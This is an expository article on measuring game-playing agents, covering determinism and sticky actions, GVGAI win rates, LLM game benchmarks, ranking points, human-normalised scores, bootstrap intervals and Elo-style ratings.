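Without sticky actions, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN on Asterix and Space Invaders. The Brute lost most of its score on every game when sticky actions were added, while DQN's score barely changed. A third agent, which used hand-designed features of the screen, lost 18 per cent of its score on Asterix and 19 per cent on Space Invaders, so sticky actions can also make a game somewhat harder for agents that react to the screen.

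Other remedies have their own drawbacks. Some researchers began each game with a random number of steps in which the agent did nothing. But the game was deterministic after that, and methods like the Brute still did well. In Freeway, the delay had no effect. Others replaced some of the agent's actions with random ones. In Q*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid, one random action can send the player off the edge. Sticky actions are less disruptive because the agent can send a new command before the old one does any damage.

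A GVGAI planning agent can search for a winning sequence with its forward model instead of memorising one. In a deterministic game, the model is an exact copy of the game, so any sequence that wins in simulation will also win the real play. In a stochastic game, the same sequence may fail, so the agent has to keep adjusting its plan. A high win rate on a deterministic level therefore shows that the agent can find at least one plan that works. On a stochastic level, it shows that the agent can handle many different courses of play, at least where chance has a real effect on the outcome.

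### An experiment split by game type

The 2017 analysis by Gaina and colleagues is one of the most detailed attempts to separate results on the two types of game. They tested rolling horizon evolution on the ten deterministic and ten stochastic games, combining seven population sizes from 1 to 20 sequences with seven sequence lengths from 6 to 20 actions, for a total of 49 settings. In each setting, the agent played every game 100 times, 20 on each level. It could call the forward model 480 times per step, the average number of calls sample MCTS makes in 40 milliseconds.

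The suite average ranged from 33.15 per cent, for one sequence of 20 actions, to 47.5 per cent, for 20 sequences of 20 actions. Longer sequences helped only when the agent kept several of them. With one sequence, going from 6 to 20 actions lowered the average by 2.3 points, while with 20 sequences the same change raised it by 4.75 points.

Win rates on individual games often changed much more than the average. Increasing the number of sequences from one to 20 raised the win rate on Chopper from 29 to 98 per cent. On Butterflies, lengthening two sequences from 6 to 20 actions each lowered the win rate from 91 to 75 per cent. The win rates on Aliens and Intersection could not improve because the agent already won every play.

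To decide whether such changes were more than luck, Gaina and colleagues used the Mann-Whitney test on each game. The test ranks two agents' results together and checks whether one agent's results tend to rank higher. They called a difference significant if two equally good agents would have less than a 5 per cent chance of showing one at least as large. At that threshold, such agents will still differ significantly on about one game in 20. The change on Chopper is far beyond the threshold. A rise from 0 to 10 per cent on Crossfire, with a reported probability of 2 per cent, is less convincing because the study made so many comparisons.

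They then compared evolution with sample MCTS and with random search. The random search agent uses its 480 calls to simulate 24 random sequences of 20 actions and plays the first action of the best one, so it has no budget left for evolution. With a larger budget, the same agent can improve its 24 sequences. The table shows average win percentages.

| Agent | Calls per step | All 20 games | Deterministic | Stochastic |
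|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample MCTS | 480 | 41.45 | 22.20 | 60.70 |
| Random search | 480 | 46.60 | 32.90 | 60.30 |
| Evolution | 960 | 47.85 | 34.60 | 61.10 |
| Evolution | 1,920 | 48.25 | 36.30 | 60.20 |

Random search did about as well as the best evolutionary settings with the same budget. It also beat tree search by 10.7 points on the deterministic games, but the two were level on the stochastic ones. Looking further ahead could explain part of the gap, but it is not the main reason. Random search simulated 20 actions and tree search only ten, yet evolution with 20 sequences of ten actions still won 31.5 per cent on the deterministic games.

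More computation also helped only on the deterministic games. Gaina and colleagues suggest this is because one simulation gives the exact value of a plan when nothing is random, whereas in a stochastic game a lucky simulation may make a plan look better than it is.

The paper gives an error of about 2.4 points for most of the suite averages, but this is the mean of the 20 individual games' standard errors. The error in a 20-game average due to variation between repeated plays is smaller, about 0.5 to 0.8 points, because errors on different games partly cancel out. The printed figures therefore make the differences between agents on these games look less certain than they are. Neither error includes the uncertainty from the choice of games.

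That uncertainty prevents any general conclusion about deterministic and stochastic games. The smallest agent in the seeding study won 19.4 per cent of its plays on the ten deterministic games and 42.4 per cent on the ten stochastic ones. The gap of 23 points has a standard error of about 14.5 points, because win rates vary so much within each group. Two groups of ten games could differ that much even if they were chosen without regard to whether the games were stochastic.

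The results also can't show that determinism caused tree search to do badly, because the deterministic and stochastic games differ in features other than chance. Two games with a 50-point gap each would be enough to move a ten-game average by 10 points. Two likely candidates are Escape and Wait for Breakfast, deterministic games on which the seeding study found tree search especially weak.

"Stochastic" also covers games with very different amounts of chance. In Aliens, the only random events are the bombs. In Survive Zombies, many characters move at random and objects appear at random. A fairer test would vary only the amount of chance within one game, as sticky actions do on Atari.

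### Chance between two players

When two agents play each other, chance pulls their win rates together. Suppose the better player wins a fraction p of games decided by skill, and a coin flip decides a fraction c of all games. The better player's overall win rate is then

(1 − c)p + c/2

Suppose a player wins 90 per cent of games against an opponent when no coin flips are involved. If coin flips decided three-quarters of the games, the same player would win only 60 per cent, and the lead over 50 per cent would shrink from 40 percentage points to 10. Measuring the smaller lead with the same relative precision takes about 43 times as many games, because the lead is a quarter of the size and individual results vary more when the players are closer to even.

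Poker is close to this example. *ELO System for Skat and Other Games of Chance* (2021) cites a finding that poker involves about as much skill as chess would if coin flips decided 75 per cent of the results. Over about 100 games, a poker player one standard deviation better than an opponent has a 75 per cent chance of winning more games than that opponent. This corresponds to winning only about 53 or 54 per cent of single games.

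A game with a small gap can still require a lot of skill. *Ludometrics* (2018) treats luck and skill as separate quantities, with poker high in both, chess high only in skill, slot machines high only in luck, and tic-tac-toe low in both.

Games without chance can have the opposite problem, where a modest difference in play leads one side to lose every game. Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, tested language models on three deterministic games using their own framework, PlyBench. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 each won all ten games of Connect Four against a random player and lost all ten against a tree search with 5,000 simulations per move. Because both win rates are at an extreme, they give little information about how far the models are from either opponent. Ten games is also a small sample, so the Wilson interval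 for each model's win rate against tree search runs from 0 to 28 per cent.

In the other two games, the rules largely fix the win rate against a perfect opponent. In the version of Nim that the models played, the second player can always win. Each model moved first in half of its 100 games, so perfect play would give it 50 wins, and most models achieved that. In tic-tac-toe, a perfect opponent never loses, so every model had a win rate of zero. But Gemini 3.1 Pro drew all 100 games, while GPT-5 nano drew 76, lost 22 and failed to give a legal move in two.

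To tell such players apart, Rada and Lisý checked each move against a perfect solver and left out positions where every legal move was equally good. In tic-tac-toe, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose a best move every time and GPT-5 nano 88 per cent of the time. This measure works only for games small enough to solve. Playing against a weaker opponent can also reveal differences. Against a tree search with 1,000 simulations, the models' win rates at Nim ranged from 68 to 100 per cent.

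PlyBench includes no games of chance, but an earlier suite, *GTBench* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), includes both deterministic and stochastic games. *GTBench* had language models play ten games, with 50 matches per pairing and each side starting half of them. It measured the result by relative advantage, which is a player's total score minus the opponent's, divided by the sum of the two. For games that one side wins and the other loses, with a draw counted as half a win, this equals twice the win rate minus one. A win rate of 75 per cent therefore becomes 0.5, and a win rate of 50 per cent becomes 0.

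Language models of the time, such as GPT-4, almost always lost to tree search at tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, Breakthrough and Nim, which have no chance or hidden information. Duan and colleagues describe the models as competitive in games with either, although their slides for *GTBench* limit this to some of those games.

Chance alone would bring the results closer together even if the models played no better, so the closer results do not show that language models reason better under uncertainty. Most of the games with chance, such as Kuhn Poker and Liar's Dice, also hide information from the players, which makes tree search harder. Only Pig, a dice game, combines chance with full information. It is therefore unclear how much of the change comes from chance, from hidden information and from the models themselves.

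### Spending plays where they could change the answer

Giving every agent the same number of plays on every game wastes plays when some results are almost certain and others are close. *Best Agent Identification for General Game Playing* (Stephenson, Newcombe and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to decide which agent should play which game next. The method is meant to find a good agent for each game, not to rank the agents over the whole suite.

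The method starts with one play by every agent on every game. For each game, it treats the agent with the highest win rate so far as the leader and calculates a confidence interval, such as the Wilson interval, for every agent. It then calculates a value for each agent that estimates how much the choice of leader could matter. The leader's value is its current win rate minus the lower end of its interval, since its true rate could be that much lower. Any other agent's value is the upper end of its own interval minus the leader's current win rate. The method gives the next play to the agent and game with the largest value, then repeats the calculation.

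Suppose the two best agents on an easy game have won 98 and 97 of 100 plays, and the two best on a second game have won 5 and 4 of 10. The leader's value is its win rate minus the lower bound of its 95 per cent Wilson interval, and the other agent's value is the upper bound of its own interval minus the leader's win rate. These values are about 0.05 and 0.01 on the easy game and about 0.26 and 0.19 on the second, so the next play goes to the leader of the second game. More plays of the easy game might eventually show which agent is better there, but choosing the worse one would barely lower the win rate.

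Stephenson and colleagues tested the method on stored results. For GVGAI, they reused the plays of 27 agents on 108 games from the 2018 study of information gain. For Ludii, they used 29 versions of one search agent, each with a different way of judging positions, on 1,085 games. In both collections, most win rates are close to 0 or 100 per cent. Several agents tie for first place on 26 of the GVGAI games and 370 of the Ludii games.

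Each method had 50,000 plays, which is about 17 per pair of agent and game for GVGAI and only two for Ludii. Each test was repeated ten times. The measure was simple regret, the average gap in win rate between the chosen agent and the best one. The table shows how much lower the new method's regret was, averaged over the whole run. UCB-E, an older method that favours agents with a high upper estimate, came closest overall.

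| Data | Reduction compared with equal plays | Reduction compared with UCB-E |
|---|---|---|
| GVGAI, all five levels | 64.5% | 35.7% |
| GVGAI, first level only | 70.5% | 47.3% |
| Ludii | 55.7% | 35.5% |

The method did less well at identifying the single best agent. Its error rate was about 10 per cent lower than UCB-E's on GVGAI with all levels and on Ludii, and 20 per cent lower on the first GVGAI levels. A version that gave every game the same number of plays, and used the new rule only to choose between agents, made fewer of these errors. The full method stops testing when the remaining candidates are nearly equal, which keeps regret low but often leaves it unclear which is best.

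The intervals that worked best change only when an agent plays again, so an agent that is very unlucky early on may never get another chance. Stephenson and colleagues consider this unlikely but possible, and suggest widening the intervals as the test goes on. They also assumed that all plays take the same time, but a strong agent may win an easy game quickly and take much longer to lose a hard one.

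Comparing agents across a suite with such results requires accounting for the uneven numbers of plays. Pooling all the plays would give the most weight to the games where choosing an agent was hardest. Averaging the per-game win rates avoids this, but if the method dropped an agent after a few bad plays, its win rate on that game is based only on those plays.

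## How do ranking points work, and do they reward generality?

The GVGAI organisers rank agents by the points they earn in each game, not by their average win rate. They intend this system to reward generality, and we can use the published results to check how far it does.

### From 500 plays to one total

In the 2014 contest, each agent played each of the ten secret games 50 times, ten times per level. For each game, the organisers ranked the 18 agents by total wins. They broke ties by higher total score, then by lower total time.

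The top ten agents in each game earned 25, 18, 15, 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 and 1 points, and the rest earned none. The agent with the most points over the ten games won the contest. When two agents tied on points, the organisers compared their numbers of first places, then second places, and so on until one was ahead.

Suppose only three agents enter. Agent A wins 31 of its 50 plays of a game, while B and C win 30 each and B has a higher score than C. A gets 25 points, B gets 18 and C gets 15. They would get the same points if A won all 50 plays, B won one and C won none.

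The scale comes from Formula 1 motor racing. The University of Adelaide's *Competition Setting and Rules* applies it to simulated car races, where finishing order is the natural result. GVGAI kept it for its later planning and learning tracks, as Perez-Liebana and colleagues describe.

The rule about time later changed. Under the 2014 rule, if two agents lost every play with the same score, the one that lost sooner placed higher. In the version that Perez-Liebana sets out, a win at step t counts as t, a loss at step t counts as 2,000 − t, and lower is better. For example, a loss after 1,900 steps counts as 100, and a loss after 100 steps counts as 1,900. The new rule favours agents that win quickly or hold out longer before losing.

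Score and time matter most when there are few plays. The organisers also published rankings for the open games and the validation games, in which each agent played each level only once. An agent could win between zero and five times in a game, so some of the 18 agents had to tie on wins in every game, and score or time decided their order.

### Why the organisers did not just count wins

Perez and colleagues argue that the percentage of wins is a poor measure of generality because it combines the wins from all games. An agent could almost match the 2014 winner's rate by winning every play of five games and none of the other five.

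But a points total, like a win total, is a sum over games. In a ten-game contest, one game can supply at most a tenth of the possible wins (50 of 500) or points (25 of 250). Neither system requires an agent to do reasonably well on every game.

Ranking points have an advantage when some games are much harder than others. Suppose A wins 50 plays of an easy game and B wins 40, while on a hard game A wins none and B wins five. A has more wins in total, 50 to 45, because the easy game allows larger margins. If only these two enter, each comes first in one game and second in the other, so they tie at 43 points. Ranking points weight the two games equally, so B gets more credit for winning plays of both than it would from total wins.

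Ranking also lets the organisers use scores from games with very different scales. Adding up raw scores would give far more weight to games with large rewards, such as Eggomania, than to games like Frogs.

### The 2014 final table

The table shows the final result of the 2014 contest. OLETS entered under the name Adrienctx. The organisers ranked four of their own example agents (SampleMCTS, SampleGA, Random and OneStepLookAhead) together with the 14 entries. The last column gives the number of games in which each agent earned at least one point.

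| Place | Agent | Points | Wins out of 500 | Place by wins | Games with points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | adrienctx | 158 | 256 | 1 | 8 |
| 2 | JinJerry | 148 | 216 | 2 | 10 |
| 3 | SampleMCTS | 99 | 158 | 3 | 8 |
| 4 | Shmokin | 77 | 127 | 6 | 7 |
| 5 | Normal MCTS | 68 | 102 | 9 | 8 |
| 6 | culim | 61 | 124 | 7 | 10 |
| 7 | MMbot | 59 | 130 | 5 | 7 |
| 8 | TESTGAG | 52 | 68 | 14 | 6 |
| 9 | Yraid | 49 | 93 | 10 | 5 |
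| 10 | T2Thompson | 47 | 87 | 11 | 4 |
| 11 | MnMCTS | 47 | 109 | 8 | 6 |
| 12 | SampleGA | 40 | 76 | 13 | 6 |
| 13 | IdealStandard | 39 | 134 | 4 | 5 |
| 14 | Random | 35 | 78 | 12 | 3 |
| 15 | Tichau | 30 | 55 | 15 | 4 |
| 16 | OneStepLookAhead | 17 | 51 | 17 | 3 |
| 17 | levis501 | 11 | 50 | 18 | 4 |
| 18 | LCU 14 | 4 | 54 | 16 | 1 |

Ranking the agents by points and by wins gives similar orders. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, is about 0.83. The top three agents are the same either way. Much of the disagreement comes from IdealStandard, which is fourth by wins and thirteenth by points. Without it, the correlation rises to 0.91.

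IdealStandard plans paths to portals and to things it can pick up. It came first in game 7, which resembles Camel Race, where the player has to reach a portal before the other camels do. Perez and colleagues treat IdealStandard as an extreme case of an agent that excels in some games but does poorly overall.

The figures only partly support that reading. IdealStandard played game 7 50 times, so at least 84 of its 134 wins came from the other nine games. TESTGAG won only 68 plays across all ten games, yet finished five places higher. IdealStandard earned 14 points outside game 7, so most of its other wins must have come in games where several agents did at least as well. Those wins show some ability, but they earned it few or no points.

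An agent can also earn many points without playing well. In game 4, the random agent came second and took 18 points. Tichau, which tries the "use" action at every step of every game, came sixth, while adrienctx was outside the top ten. Tichau also came third in game 10. The 18 agents won only 22 per cent of their plays. When nearly all of them lose a game, a few lucky wins or a slightly higher score may earn a high place.

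Adrienctx won overall, coming first in five games but earning no points in two. JinJerry had the most even results. It came first only once but earned at least six points in each of the ten games. This record somewhat overstates how well it played. In game 2, JinJerry and four other agents, including Tichau, each got six points, apparently because they tied on wins, score and time.

The contest was also close. In games 1, 3 and 8, adrienctx came first and JinJerry second. Swapping their places in any one of those games would have made JinJerry the winner by 155 points to 151. With 50 plays each and win rates near 50 per cent, the difference in wins between two agents on one game has a standard error of about five, so a lead of two or three wins could be luck and still decide the contest. The final table lists points rather than wins for each game, so it does not show whether any of the three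 was that close.

### How a narrower agent can win

Suppose agent G wins 60 per cent of its plays in all ten games, while agent S wins 61 per cent in six games and none in the other four. G's average is 60 per cent and S's is 36.6 per cent. If only these two enter, their points are:

S: 6 × 25 + 4 × 18 = 222

G: 6 × 18 + 4 × 25 = 208

S wins the contest even though it cannot win a single play in four of the games. In each of those games, it gets only seven points fewer than the first-place agent, because the worse of two agents still gets the 18 points for second place.

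The result depends on how many other agents enter. If one joins that wins 30 per cent of its plays in every game, S drops to third in the four games it cannot win, and its lead over G shrinks to 210 points against 208. If another joins that wins 20 per cent everywhere, G leads by 208 to 198. Failing at a game therefore loses an agent more points in a large field, as the organisers wanted.

In a real contest, luck would often reverse a lead of one percentage point, so S could not count on coming first in all six games. But if it won 80 per cent of its plays in those games, it would usually come first in all of them. The points in the two-agent contest would again be 222 to 208, and S's average of 48 per cent would still be well below G's.

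Even in a large field, the Formula 1 scale can favour uneven results, because first place earns seven points more than second and no other step is worth more than three. An agent that comes first in five of ten games and outside the top ten in the rest gets 125 points, while an agent that comes fourth in all ten gets 120.

This feature of the scale affected the 2014 result. On an even scale of 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1, JinJerry would have beaten adrienctx by 76 points to 69. Adrienctx still won 40 more plays, so the even scale does not prove that JinJerry was better. But the official ranking partly reflects how much more the organisers chose to give for first place than for second.

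### What happens when one agent withdraws

Removing one agent from the contest can also change the order of the others, a problem familiar from voting theory. Removing SampleMCTS is a realistic test because it was the organisers' own example and they could have left it out of the ranking.

In the real table, MnMCTS and T2Thompson both have 47 points. Neither came first in any game, but T2Thompson came second twice and MnMCTS once, so T2Thompson placed higher. If SampleMCTS is removed, every agent that finished behind it moves up one place. MnMCTS earned points in six games and was behind SampleMCTS in all six. It gains two points in each of games 1, 2, 7 and 8, one in game 5 and seven in game 6, where it moves from second to first. Its total rises from 47 to 63.

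The other new totals are slightly uncertain because the table shows zero for every place below tenth. An agent that came eleventh behind SampleMCTS would move up to tenth and gain a point, but one that came fifteenth would gain nothing. An agent's highest possible total assumes that it came eleventh in every game where it earned nothing and SampleMCTS earned points.

| Agent | Points with SampleMCTS | Lowest total without it | Highest total without it |
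|---|---|---|---|
| MnMCTS | 47 | 63 | 65 |
| TESTGAG | 52 | 56 | 60 |
| Yraid | 49 | 51 | 56 |
| T2Thompson | 47 | 48 | 54 |

The missing places therefore cannot undo the result. MnMCTS overtakes all three of the others, although nobody played differently.

MnMCTS gains so much because it is a variant of SampleMCTS and tends to do well in the same games. In game 6, forms of Monte Carlo tree search took the first four places. When similar agents enter together, the best of them pushes the others down the rankings in the games that suit them all, while an agent with unusual strengths has fewer such rivals.

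This also weakens the suggestion by Gaina and colleagues (2017) that tree search is more general than basic rolling horizon evolution. They based it on a ranking of sample MCTS, random search and three evolutionary agents, which were the same agent as random search but with a larger computing budget. Sample MCTS got 316 points and random search 271, although sample MCTS won fewer plays.

The gap could instead reflect the choice of opponents. Suppose that in some games tree search comes first and random search last, while in all the others tree search comes last and random search fourth. Tree search gains 15 points on random search in each game of the first kind (25 to 10) and loses only two in each of the others (10 to 12). Over 20 games, tree search would need to come first in only three to finish ahead, by 245 points to 234. Real results are less neat, but an agent can earn a higher total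 than another without beating it in more games.

In two-player contests, the other entrants also affect how often an agent wins. Before GVGAI had a two-player track, Perez and colleagues warned that somebody could design a mediocre agent to exploit many similar weak ones. They recommended giving more credit for beating strong opponents.

In *The 2016 Two-Player GVGAI Competition*, Gaina, Couëtoux and colleagues (2017) accept that a difference in points is "not necessarily significant", but still consider the system a valid way to choose a winner because it rewards both generality and high places. The 2016 championship, which added up the points from two contests, gives some support to this view. The overall winner was adrienctx, followed by MaastCTS2. ToVo2 and Number27, which had each won one of the contests, finished third and fourth. ToVo2 won the first contest but did worse than a sample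 tree-search agent in half of the second contest's test games, so adding up points over more games counted against it. Perez-Liebana's later list names adrienctx as the winner of the second contest, but the competition report and the GVGAI survey both name Number27.

Points only compare agents with each other, so they do not show how well any of them played. Perez-Liebana lists eight single-player contests between 2014 and 2018, in which the winning agents won between 35.8 and 63.8 per cent of their plays. For the two-player contests, the list gives only the winners' points, which range from 142 to 178. These totals do not show how often those agents won, or whether the 2018 agents were better than the 2016 ones.

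### Points, wins and games won side by side

*Ensemble Decision Systems for General Video Game Playing* (Anderson, Rodgers and colleagues, 2019) reported three measures for the same agents. The test set combined the 20 games used in earlier studies with the ten games that had supplied the most information about agents. Two games were in both sets, which left 28. Twelve agents played each level 30 times, for 150 plays per game.

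Six of the agents came with GVGAI. The other six were ensembles, in which several algorithms each examine the current state and propose an action. Most of the ensembles give each proposed action a value and choose the action with the highest value. In OLETSExpSc, for example, one copy of OLETS tries to win and raise the score, while another tries to reach places the player has not visited. The two copies share the 40 milliseconds available for each action.

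The last column of the table counts the games in which the agent won at least one of its 150 plays.

| Agent | Type | Points | Plays won (%) | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLETS | Sample | 501 | 55.69 | 25 |
| OLETSExpSc | Ensemble | 463 | 53.59 | 27 |
| BestExpSc | Ensemble | 318 | 42.86 | 24 |
| OLETSExpScAsync | Ensemble | 316 | 45.52 | 24 |
| Sample MCTS | Sample | 253 | 40.00 | 19 |
| Random search | Sample | 237 | 39.76 | 22 |
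| BestFourDiplo | Ensemble | 213 | 33.02 | 23 |
| Rolling horizon evolution | Sample | 194 | 36.71 | 23 |
| BestFour | Ensemble | 182 | 28.93 | 22 |
| MCTSExpSc | Ensemble | 181 | 33.29 | 22 |
| One-step look-ahead | Sample | 88 | 21.48 | 12 |
| Random actions | Sample | 29 | 9.29 | 15 |

OLETS leads in points and plays won, but OLETSExpSc won at least one play in two more games than OLETS did. Anderson and colleagues conclude that ensembles make agents more general without giving up much of their strength.

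In this study, ranking points added little to what win percentage already showed. If points rewarded breadth, they should correlate more strongly with the number of games won than win percentage does, but the rank correlations are almost the same, at 0.83 for points and 0.82 for win percentage. Points and win percentage correlate with each other at 0.96. Sample MCTS, for instance, is fifth by both but tenth by games won. The sample is small, though, with twelve agents, many of which share algorithms.

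### When wins and score disagree

The study's results for Lemmings also show the effect of ranking by wins before score. The player has to dig through walls so that small creatures can reach an exit, losing one point for each piece of wall and gaining only two for each creature that gets out. OLETS avoided losing points and had one of the highest average scores, but it never won. OLETSExpScAsync won 43 of its 150 plays despite having one of the lowest average scores, so ranking by wins first puts it ahead of OLETS.

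The same rule works less well in Invest, where the player collects coins and can give them to investors, who later return more. In this study, agents could win by staying out of debt, whereas no agent in the earlier information-gain study could win the game. Sample MCTS never lost, but like the other sample agents it averaged five points or fewer. BestFour averaged 123. MCTSExpSc also scored much more than the sample agents, but it took risks and lost some plays, so it ranks below sample MCTS under the GVGAI rules, no matter how much higher its score is.

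Butterflies raises a similar difficulty. The player wins by catching all the butterflies before they have opened every cocoon, and each catch earns two points. An open cocoon releases another butterfly, so an agent that waits can score more but is more likely to lose. When all the agents win every play, the ranking rewards waiting, but an agent that loses even one play because it waited ranks below all those that won every time.

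Anderson (2020), in *General Video Game Playing using Ensemble Decision Systems*, asks whether an agent that wins with a poor score is better than one that scores very well but wins less often. No single priority order for wins, score and time gives a sensible answer for all three games.

### How often must an agent win for a game to count?

The number of games won has a serious weakness of its own, because a single lucky win in a game counts as much as 150 wins. OLETS won one play of the game Sister Saviour and OLETSExpSc won 59, but both get credit for one game. The agent that acts at random also ranks above one-step look-ahead by this measure, with 15 games won to 12, despite winning less than half as many plays.

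The count also rises with the number of plays. An agent with a 1 per cent chance of winning each play has a 39 per cent chance of winning at least once in 50 plays, and a 78 per cent chance in 150. Researchers could make an agent look more general just by running it longer.

Anderson accepts that the measure has problems and uses a better one in later experiments, which covered 32 games with 250 plays of each. The new measure is the number of games in which an agent won at least 10 per cent of its plays, at least 20 per cent, and so on up to 90 per cent. The table gives some results for two sample agents and the ensembles built from them.

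| Agent | At least one win | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLETS | 29 | 25 | 24 | 21 | 16 | 10 |
| OLETSExpSc | 31 | 27 | 23 | 18 | 16 | 10 |
| Sample MCTS | 24 | 17 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
| MCTSExpSc | 28 | 21 | 14 | 11 | 8 | 6 |

OLETS won 59.8 per cent of all its plays and the ensemble OLETSExpSc won 59.1 per cent. Anderson concludes that the ensemble gives up a little of its win rate for greater generality. That holds if a game counts when an agent wins at least one play in ten. If the agent must win at least half its plays, OLETS leads by 21 games to 18. The reversal is larger for sample MCTS and its ensemble. That ensemble wins at least occasionally in four more games than sample MCTS, but wins at least half its plays in four fewer.

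## Do other ways of combining results rank agents better?

Win rates leave out the score, and ranking points don't show how far apart two agents were. Researchers working with other suites have tried rescaling scores, rating agents by the opponents they beat, and treating each game's ranking of the agents as a vote, but each method corrects some faults and introduces others.

### Scores on a human scale

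A thousand points may be a triumph in one Atari game and a poor start in another. Human-normalised scores put all the games on one scale:

normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

A normalised score of 0 matches random play, and a score of 1 matches a human player. If random play earns 200 points in a game, a human earns 1,200 and the agent earns 950, the agent's normalised score is 750/1,000, or 0.75.

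Researchers can then average the scores, but the scores have no upper limit. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, compared learning agents on 55 Atari games, and two of them, DreamerV2 and M-IQN, scored above 50 on James Bond. A score of 50 on one game adds 0.91 to a 55-game mean, while playing every game at human level gives a mean of 1.

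For this reason many papers report the median, but an agent can score zero on 27 of 55 games without lowering its median. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest. They also suggest the optimality gap, which is the average shortfall from a score of 1, counting any score above 1 as 1. A lower gap is better. The table applies all four measures to two invented agents on eight games.

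| Agent | Normalised scores | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean | Optimality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0, 0, 0, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 40 | 5.5 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| Y | 0.7, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

X does no better than random play on three games, yet it has a higher mean and median than Y. The interquartile mean ranks Y first, but only because X fails on more than a quarter of the games. If X had failed on only two games, trimming would have removed both failures. The optimality gap counts every failure, so it is more useful for judging how evenly an agent succeeds.

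### How far to trust an aggregate score

Training the same learning algorithm twice can produce agents of very different strength, a source of luck that planning agents lack. Agarwal and colleagues studied this on Atari 100k, a test in which an algorithm gets only two to three hours of play on each of 26 games. Most papers had reported three or five training runs. Agarwal and colleagues ran five algorithms 100 times each, then drew small samples from those runs to see how much a published result could vary.

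The medians varied so much that it took about 25 runs to reliably detect a 25 per cent improvement, and about 100 to detect a 10 per cent one. The published medians had ranked the algorithm OTR ahead of another, DER, but the larger sample suggested that DER may be better. The interquartile mean needed far fewer runs because it uses half of the results, whereas the median depends on the size of only one or two.

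To show the remaining uncertainty, Agarwal and colleagues recommend a stratified bootstrap. If an agent has ten runs on each game, a program draws ten results per game from those runs, with replacement, so some runs can appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates the interquartile mean of the draws and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95 per cent of these means form the confidence interval. In their tests, ten runs per game gave accurate intervals, but three made them too narrow.

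Every resampled set contains the same games, so the interval reflects luck in the runs but not the error from the choice of games. Even so, it cast doubt on several claims of progress. M-IQN's reported median was better than that of a version of Rainbow, an earlier Atari agent, but their intervals overlapped heavily. On Procgen, a suite of 16 tasks, an algorithm called UCB-DrAC had only a 40 to 50 per cent chance of outscoring PLR, a method it was reported to improve on.

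Researchers still use these tools. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports interquartile means with intervals from 2,000 resamples. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends bootstrap intervals for results across several tasks and a correction for comparing many algorithms at once.

### Ratings from head-to-head play

When agents play each other, a win against a strong opponent is better evidence of skill than a win against a weak one. Arpad Elo's rating system, which he designed for chess, takes this into account. If A has rating R_A and B has rating R_B, A's expected score is

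E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. A player rated 1,700 should therefore score about 0.76 against one rated 1,500. After each game, A's rating changes by K × (result − E_A), where K is often 16 or 32. With K = 32, the weaker player gains about 24 points for an upset, while the stronger player gains only about 8 for the expected win. The system can also compare agents that have never met, as long as they have opponents in common.

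A new player's Elo rating is unreliable because it is based on only a few games. Glicko adds a rating deviation, which measures this uncertainty and grows when a player is inactive. Glicko-2 also tracks volatility, or how erratic a player's results are. In *Predicting Dominance Rankings for Score-based Games*, Samothrakis, Perez and colleagues compared Glicko with a version of Elo on a contest in which some programs steer Ms Pac-Man and others steer the ghosts. Under average scores, a program could rank high by beating a few opponents by large margins and doing moderately well against the rest. They instead had two Ms Pac-Man programs face the same ghosts and counted the higher score as a win. They recommended Glicko for contests that accept new entries continually.

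The two-player GVGAI track adopted Glicko-2 for its online rankings in 2016, giving each agent a separate rating for each game. New players normally start at 1,500, but the average rating in the game Capture Flag was only 490, so the organisers started newcomers at each game's average. They then converted the ratings into Formula 1 points. For the final test games they based the points on win percentage instead, but Gaina and colleagues also published each agent's average rating. The table shows the four leading agents' total points and average ratings across the year's two contests.

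| Agent | Ranking points | Average Glicko-2 rating |
|---|---|---|
| adrienctx | 271 | 963 |
| MaastCTS2 | 249 | 1,005 |
| ToVo2 | 246 | 991 |
| Number27 | 243 | 984 |

The agent that won on points ranks last of the four by average rating. Gaina and colleagues argue that average ratings can favour agents that do very well in some games and very badly in others. Adrienctx earned points in all 20 test games, while MaastCTS2 earned none in three of them. But with only 13 agents, an agent only had to finish in the top ten to earn points in a game. Average ratings, like raw scores, also give more weight to games where results are widely spread, so very hard games, where every agent's rating stays near zero, count for less.

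Gaina and colleagues also note that agents lower in the points table generally have lower average ratings, and they take this as support for points as a measure of generality. This is weak support, because points and ratings would also agree if both measured overall strength.

### What a single rating hides

Suppose agent A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. If the three win rates are equal, Elo gives all three the same rating and predicts an even contest between any two of them.

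Cycles also occur among real programs. In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) calculated Elo ratings for seven versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and for a rival called Zen. The value version of AlphaGo used a network that judges positions, and the policy version used a network that proposes moves. The table shows the first-named program's actual win rate and two predictions of it, in per cent.

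| Match | Actual | Elo | Elo with two extra numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70 | 41 | 72 |
| Policy version against Zen | 100 | 67 | 98 |
| Zen against value version | 60 | 42 | 55 |

Elo gives the wrong favourite in two of the three matches. The last column comes from an extension of Elo by Balduzzi and colleagues, which gives each program two numbers besides its rating to describe its place in a cycle. The extension predicts the matches well, but the extra numbers don't rank the programs, because a cycle has no best member.

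Near-copies of an agent also distort Elo ratings. In another example from Balduzzi and colleagues, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 90 per cent of games, and all three agents have a rating of 0. Adding a second copy of C lowers A's rating to −63 and raises B's to 63. Elo then predicts that B will beat A about two-thirds of the time, but B still wins only 10 per cent of their games.

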